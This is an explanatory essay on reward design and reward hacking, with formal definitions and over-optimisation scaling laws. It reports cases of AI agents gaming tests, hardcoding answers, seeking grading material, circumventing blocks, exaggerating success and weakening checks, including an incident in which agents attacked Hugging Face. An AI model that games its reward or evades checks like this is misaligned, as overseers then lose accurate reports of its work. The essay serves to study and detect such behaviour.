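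Tests with one signal removed make the explanation for EFCA's gain less certain. The score dropped to 91.0 without the medium-term signal and to 91.4 without the short-term one. HGPO without any reweighting scored 92.0, so neither signal helped on its own. They may work only in combination, but with three seeds and a standard deviation of about 1 point, some of the gain could be chance. Huo and colleagues also took many of the results for other methods from earlier articles instead of rerunning those methods.

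The formula handles pointless steps in successful attempts better than useful steps in failed ones. If failure has a return of 0, a useful step weighted by 1.6 still gets 0. If failure has a return of −1, a useful step gets −1.6 and a useless one gets −0.4, so the useful step is penalized more. Adding a potential function for progress could reward useful steps in a failed attempt, though the agent would lose any remaining potential at the end.

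EFCA's weights don't have the form required by the shaping theorem either. An agent that repeatedly picks up a mug and puts it down would get positive responses throughout, and the medium-term signal wouldn't detect the loop. The damage is limited because the weights multiply a return that depends on finishing the task, so an agent that never finishes gains nothing from the loop, unlike the circling bicycle. But if the agent does finish, training will strengthen its habit of picking up the mug and putting it down for no reason.

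### Choosing where to put the reward

A single final reward is the best starting point if the designer can check success reliably and the agent already succeeds sometimes. It gives the agent the fewest ways to earn reward without succeeding. The designer can estimate from a few hundred attempts whether this reward gives the agent enough information to learn from. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and the agent will learn almost nothing from the other groups. If a quarter of attempts succeed, about 90% of groups will contain one. For long answers from a language model, dividing the final score among the tokens takes almost no extra work and is worth trying before the designer collects more labels.

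Shaping is the next choice if successes are too rare and the designer can estimate progress from the current state. The added reward should have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is 0 at every ending. A bonus for progress without a matching penalty for going back isn't safe, even if it works in the first few runs. Before training, the designer can set γ = 1 and sum the added rewards around some short loops. Each total should be exactly 0.

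Step grading makes sense when a correct result isn't enough, or when nobody can check the result but someone can check the steps. It takes more work, since a twenty-step solution needs twenty judgements instead of one. The designer should test the grader on padded solutions, merged steps and confident mistakes before training against it. If the steps matter only because they lead to the right answer, the scores should be used to define a potential function for reward shaping.

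Clip comparisons suit tasks where the designer can't write a test for success or an estimate of progress, but people can recognise good behaviour within a few seconds. If people often say they can't compare the clips, or change their minds after seeing what happened next, the clips are too short. If the consequences take minutes to appear, people should compare whole attempts or summaries of them. The reward model then gets less information about individual steps, and the agent again has to learn from one judgement of a long piece of work.

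## Recognising reward hacking from known cases

Reward hacking looks like success when judged by the reward alone, so to notice it, a reviewer has to check something the reward doesn't measure. What to check depends on whether the reward came from a formula, a person, a reward model or an automatic test.

### Formulas with a gap

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the game's score. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

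The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. Completing the course normally couldn't earn as many points. Each lap produced a net gain in points (a positive circuit), so more training on the same score wouldn't have removed the behaviour.

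OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games where, judged by score alone, this agent would have looked like a better racer than a person. A few seconds of video, or a count of finished races, is enough to reveal the failure.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a case in physical hardware. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates steadily, that ran at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors engineers normally use. He used an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm builds many candidate circuits, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies them. Each candidate could connect ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches.

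Transistors hardly ever start oscillating by chance, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles a second, the score was

a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − distance from target)

Here *a* is the strength of the output and *k* is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. At lower frequencies, the score equalled *a*.

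Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's tracks acting as an aerial. The scoring equipment measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Like the bicycle's progress bonus, the part of Layzell's formula that helped learning get started also rewarded something he didn't want.

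An oscilloscope, which the scoring formula didn't use, exposed these circuits. It showed a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly.

### What a person can't see

A person's approval depends on what the person can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object, using people's comparisons of video clips. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared on screen to be grasping it.

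The robot needed no notion of an evaluator to "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI described it. If people approve of clips in which the hand overlaps the object, training makes overlapping more common. More clips from the same camera wouldn't have helped, because a real grasp and a false one looked alike from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. A view from the side would also have exposed the false grasp.

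Reward hacking is harder to spot in a written argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes language models more convincing without making them more correct. One model chose between two answers to questions about stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs for difficult exercises. Both tasks have a reliable test of correctness, so the researchers could check whether people judged the models' work accurately.

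The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each exercise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the exercise's tests, 34 on average.

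Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers. They had the story at hand and three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgements. The table shows what changed with RLHF.

| Task and reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
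|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the change there isn't due to different questions. With two possible answers, random guessing gives a 50% error rate, so evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

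The evaluators made a real effort, using the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments were no longer self-contradictory. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators were more inclined to test them, but those programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

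Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but a later check weakens that claim. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports problems in the study's code. The code cut every story to at most 482 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models didn't see the story during training, so they couldn't reward correctness, and the model could get a higher reward only by sounding better.

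When the critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain most of the failure to learn correct answers. The original study's first author told the critics that the limits on the reward model followed earlier work with human judges, but the article doesn't mention these limits.

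The critics retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original measurements still show that a model can become more convincing while staying wrong if the source of its reward can't check the truth. They are little evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the relevant information. The faults affect the programming results less, although the code also cut short about 30% of the exercises. A limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

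### Length, flattery and goblins

According to research that Wen and colleagues cite, people often approve of flawed answers that are long, confident or flattering, and a reward model can learn the same bias from their ratings. For example, if a reward model adds 0.2 for each extra sentence and subtracts 0.5 for a factual error, three sentences of padding more than make up for an error.

In an experiment by Singhal and others (2023), the reward model had learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The designers wanted helpful answers, but the language model wrote longer ones of lower quality. A reviewer can look for this by tracking average answer length during training, or by comparing the quality of answers of equal length.

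Sharma and others (2023) found increased flattery, or sycophancy, in a model trained to be helpful. Their test of whether the model could mislead people used a prompt telling it to deceive them, so it is weaker evidence of what ordinary training does. To check for sycophancy, a reviewer can ask the same factual question twice, stating the opposite opinion the second time. If the answer changes to match the opinion, the model is probably sycophantic.

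A reward model can also favour a pattern that nobody meant to reward. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI explained in April 2026. The company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, but it scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which spread the habit.

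Goblins are easier to notice than flattery because a user will probably wonder why one appears in an answer about tax, but may simply believe a compliment. Showing some outputs to new evaluators helps to tell whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the human judgements. If the evaluators reject outputs that the reward model scored highly, the reward model is at fault. If they approve of those outputs but a careful expert doesn't, the fault was already in the human judgements.

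### Passing the tests without doing the task

A coding model's reward often comes from a checker that runs the program and compares its results with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the only tests are 2 + 3 and 10 + 5. A function that returns 5 for the first pair and 15 for everything else passes both tests.

Rogero's overview describes models that write the expected answers into their code or interfere with the tests. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI found examples during training by reading its models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while it works. One included the idea of making a verification function always return true. Another contained a plan to skip the real work and report success, along with the words "Let's hack."

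METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were reward hacking in its tests. A year later it had found more elaborate attempts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to a passage quoted by the interviewer Robert Wiblin. On an early version of one set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts, sometimes by seeking the grading material. The companies could redact private information or withdraw without notice, so the published report may leave out relevant cases.

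The laboratories have found similar behaviour in their own models. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers. Anthropic found 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the ways its coding agents could look up solutions online, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

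It can be hard to tell from the finished code whether an agent solved a task or looked up the solution, because the program is correct either way. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at repairing software. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from retrieving a known solution, which makes the score a poor guide to Claude Opus 4.8's ability.

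Agents also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding agents and found many cases of agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the records contained severe cases, meaning flagrant or highly consequential ones.

### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation rewarded a passing score, but its designers wanted the agents to solve the tasks within the rules.

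*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by deceiving the scorer, and many were already confident that no legitimate solution existed.

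A reviewer who searches only for stolen answers could miss an agent that spends its time finding out how its work will be graded. Such an agent may already be looking for a way around the task.

### Whether the models know better

Unlike the boat, a language model can answer questions about whether its behaviour is acceptable and follow an instruction to stop. Researchers can therefore test whether it continues after being told that the behaviour is unwanted. METR did this in 2025 by changing the instructions for one task. Rogero reproduces the results.

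| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 attempts. If so, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions brought the rate near zero.

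On its own, this doesn't prove that the model recognised its behaviour as cheating, because it may have misunderstood the instruction. The written reasoning of newer models is more direct evidence. Some of these models mention an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the July incident realised their activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would be useful to the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help.

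A model's reasoning does not always reveal reward hacking. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. All five attempted it, often without any reasoning about it in the chain of thought. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

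Some models can describe reward hacking as unwanted and still do it, but the evidence doesn't establish how often this happens. A model's notes may also leave out some of what led to its action. Training offers a simple explanation for the gap between words and behaviour. If a successful exploit earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0, training strengthens the exploit, whatever the model wrote beforehand. This fits an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which o3 favoured what the grader rewarded when it conflicted with human instructions, and did so more strongly as training progressed.

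### Bugs and anecdotes

A sceptic might object that some of the famous early cases were only software faults. In one, a simulated body used a simulator bug to slide along the ground instead of learning to walk, and the exploit disappears once the bug is fixed. People also retell such stories because they are funny, while successful runs, such as a boat finishing its race, are rarely written about.

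The first part of the objection doesn't apply to the boat or the radio. The targets in CoastRunners reappeared by design. The radio circuits ran on real transistors, and a simulation would have prevented the exploit unless somebody had thought to include radio waves from the computers in the room. Bird and Layzell also describe circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them or a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Physical environments have unexpected features too, and designers can't list them all in advance.

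The objection about anecdotes is stronger. The early cases prove that reward hacking can happen, but not how common it is. The recent studies count attempts, but their samples are also selective. METR's figure of about 80% comes from especially hard tasks, and AISI tested cybersecurity, where finding a way around obstacles is part of the job, so neither figure measures how often reward hacking happens in everyday use.

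It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except among GPT models. On one benchmark the pattern was the same but with Claude models as the exception, and on another, more capable models did less reward hacking. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Thaman found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions, so passing an easy check is weak evidence that a model won't hack on harder tasks.

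### Warning signs

Before looking at any behaviour, a reviewer should check whether the source of the reward has enough information to judge the task. If a reward model grades answers about a story without access to the story, a rising reward doesn't show that the answers are becoming more accurate. The same check applies to a camera view that hides depth and a test that covers only two inputs.

Repetition is one of the easiest signs to spot. The boat kept returning to the same three targets. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the story experiment, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter. Such a model still gets about half of a balanced set of two-choice questions right, so its accuracy looks unremarkable, and a reviewer has to count the letters to notice the problem. For longer answers, a reviewer can count phrases, compliments and words that have suddenly become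 common.

A sudden success on a very hard task deserves more attention than a failure. The reviewer should find out how the agent did it, especially if the score is higher than the intended method could earn. Adding a few tasks with no legitimate solution also helps, because a passing score on one points to an exploit or a broken checker. These tasks need an environment the agent can't leave.

In code, the reviewer should look for changes to the tests, special cases that match the test inputs, and functions that report success without doing any work. The reviewer should also check the agent's actions for attempts to find answers, hidden tests or details of the grading. The agent may mention such a plan in its chain of thought, but AISI's results mean that it may have one even if it doesn't mention it there.

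Another warning sign is that the reviewer finds the work harder to judge. If programs become harder to read during training, or arguments become harder to check while approval keeps rising, the reviewer should give a sample to someone with more time and a reliable answer key. The reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for this check, since evaluators in the story experiment accepted more of the wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF than before it.

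## Measuring the gap between the reward and the intention

To tell how much of an agent's improvement was real, or whether a different reward would have been safer, a reviewer has to compare the proxy reward with the true reward, a function that scores behaviour exactly as the designer would want. A video of a boat circling for points shows only that the reward has gone wrong. For most real tasks nobody can write down the true reward, so theorists reason about hypothetical ones, experimenters build artificial ones, and practitioners rely on audits.

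### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If J is a policy's expected return, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) < J(π′) under the proxy, and J(π) > J(π′) under the true reward

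In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the designer rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. Rewarding the bedroom as well would fix it, because cleaning the bedroom and kitchen would then earn 1, the same as cleaning the attic, and the switch would no longer raise the proxy. The proxy would still ignore the kitchen, but the kitchen is never worth more than a rewarded room.

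A proxy can also ignore differences in value. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room, so counting rooms never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The safe version is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A robot that cleans the whole house on 30% of days and does nothing on the others averages 0.9 under the proxy and 1.35 under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic every day gets 1 under both. Switching from the first behavior to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

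Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with set probabilities) only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on return being a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, where the weight is the discounted number of times the policy visits that pair. If we plot policies by these visit counts, each reward has one direction in which return rises fastest, and policies with equal returns lie on straight lines perpendicular to it. When two rewards have different directions, their lines cross, and from the crossing point some move always raises one return and lowers the other. The set of all stochastic policies has room for a small move in any direction, so it contains a policy reached by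 such a move.

Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy return, or only those that almost always choose one particular action, doesn't help, because both sets still have room for small moves in every direction. But if the set is finite, such as all the deterministic policies in a small task, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided at least two policies have different visit counts. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently tie, just before their order would reverse. The changed reward no longer distinguishes these two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The exception for finite sets offers little protection for a language model that samples its words at random.

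A proxy can be hackable even if training never hacks it. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes, which would lower its proxy reward and greatly raise the true one. That makes the proxy hackable, but training is very unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They conclude that designers have to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

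### Comparing the agent with where it started

If almost every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't distinguish sensible proxies from foolish ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that training an agent on the opposite of the true reward would also make its behaviour worse, but few people would call that reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy.

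Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In a traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because faster traffic ordinarily means shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars trained on this proxy learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

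Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
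| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The pandemic proxy left out the political harm that decisions could cause, and the insulin proxy prioritized the price of insulin over the patient's health. The gardening robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

In all five settings the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet training on it gave a worse result than no training. A good correlation on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise. The table can't show how often sensible proxies fail, though, because the researchers picked settings where earlier work had found reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite a broader test in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

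Comparing an agent with a base policy is easier than searching for any possible reversal, but it is lenient. An agent that improves greatly and then loses most of the improvement is still better than the base policy, so it doesn't count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The result also depends on the choice of base policy, since it is hard to do worse than a very poor one.

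### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap grows as optimisation continues. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

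They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the language model itself unchanged, but choosing among more answers moves the final output further from what the model would normally write. The KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. With n = 1,000 the divergence is about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it is about 10.

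In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy has a score of 0, the formulas that fitted the gold scores were

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

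Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, which are invented values.

| d | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and returns to 0 at d = α/β = 10. Over-optimisation starts at 5, but reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it starts only beyond 10, where the result is worse than the starting policy. Both values are far beyond what the researchers tested. Their largest test used 60,000 answers per prompt and reached a d of about 3.2, while reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers.

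With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to 0 at 2.72 times that distance. For α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and returns to 0 when d = 7.39. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where it predicts an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their scores remained more reliable under optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

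However, a team can't use KL divergence to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n before producing the same improvement or the same damage. KL divergence can still be used to compare training runs that use the same method, but a "safe" value found with best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

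Ordinary noise explains part of the gap. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality has a variance of 4 and the proxy's error has a variance of 1, an answer that scores 5 points above average is, on average, 4 points better. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes the proxy overstate improvement but does not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

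The gold model is the main weakness of the experiment. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but a real reward model also reflects every difference between what people choose and what they want, so the real gap could be larger than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

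### What later experiments added

Some algorithms train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these algorithms over-optimise too. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse, so padding doesn't fully explain over-optimisation.

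Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. No method of using the comparisons can then improve the average true reward by more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

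Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt.

The K in the formula explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and choosing it gives a KL divergence of about log n. The gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence.

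M limits how long this can continue. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.90, and allowing more than 7.6 nats can't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 4.07.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, and its difference from √log M wasn't statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It used no human judgements, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers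 from a fixed language model instead of training a policy.

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide errors that matter in training. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 3, 1, 2 and 0. The proxy orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. But an algorithm such as GRPO subtracts the group's average, 1.5, from each reward. Two of the four updates then go in the wrong direction, making the second answer less likely and the third more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such reversed signs often cause reward hacking. The paper still uses a gold model to measure reward hacking, so its results share the main weakness of the earlier curves.

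### Rare but enormous errors

The noise formula assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when they aren't. A reward model's errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially as they get larger, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose a language model learns to give, in 0.1% of its answers, a response that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. The average proxy reward rises by 10. If q is the new share of such answers and p was their original share, the KL divergence is roughly

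q × log(q/p)

With a light tail in which p = exp(−10,000), the KL divergence is about 10 nats, the same as for choosing the best of 60,000 answers. With a heavy tail in which p = 1/10,000³, it is about 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of answers stay the same, so the model is no more useful than before. If the tail is heavy and the errors are even larger, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards 0.

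Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. A small KL divergence is therefore reassuring only if the reward's errors are light-tailed.

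The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, so heavy tails don't explain the curves from Gao and colleagues. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are. Profit from financial trading is a plausible example.

Heavy tails also make audits harder. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of all answers. Reading the 100 answers with the highest proxy rewards would be much more likely to reveal it.

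### Auditing without a true reward

Outside an experiment, practitioners have no gold model, so they need a second measure that the agent hasn't trained on. Careful human judgement is usually closest to the intended objective. People who supplied none of the training comparisons can compare answers from the current policy and the starting policy without knowing which is which. If the two policies are equally good, 400 comparisons give a win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change of about 5 points. This method fails when the judges can't recognise a mistake, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often couldn't. Judges therefore need more time or better information than the people who produced the training data.

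Hidden tests suit tasks with checkable results. The practitioner trains the agent on one set of tests and holds back another. Suppose the pass rate on the visible tests rises from 85% to 97% while the rate on the hidden tests falls from 80% to 70%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 27, which suggests the agent is learning the visible tests instead of the task. Hidden tests miss any requirement that neither set checks, such as readable code, and they no longer reveal the gap if the agent finds them.

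A second reward model can score every answer from every saved version of the policy with very little compute. It should be trained on different data, because two models trained on the same judgements will probably share mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, for example, their scores will rise together and the comparison will show no gap. Gao and colleagues worried that reward models might agree so much that results from a gold model, which stands in for human judges, wouldn't transfer to people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the large reward model they treated as the truth could be hacked with enough optimisation.

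Reading transcripts can reveal how an agent earned its score, including exploits that nobody thought to test for. A reviewer should read both a random sample, to help estimate how common a problem is, and the highest-scoring attempts, where rare exploits are easier to find. But an agent may not mention its plan, and the reviewer may not recognise a technical exploit. Transcripts also take a long time to read, especially when agents work for hours.

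Plotting any of these measures against the proxy during training makes it more useful. The scores first need a common scale. One option is to subtract the starting policy's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation of that policy's scores. An invented training run might then look like this.

| Saved version | Proxy score | Audit score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
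| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The gap at version 1 isn't alarming, since ordinary noise would produce one. The audit score falls from 1.4 to 0.9 at version 4, which is a stronger sign of over-optimisation, though version 4 is still better than the start. If each audit score has a standard error of 0.1, versions 2 and 3 are too close to tell apart, so the practitioner has little reason to accept the larger gap at version 3.

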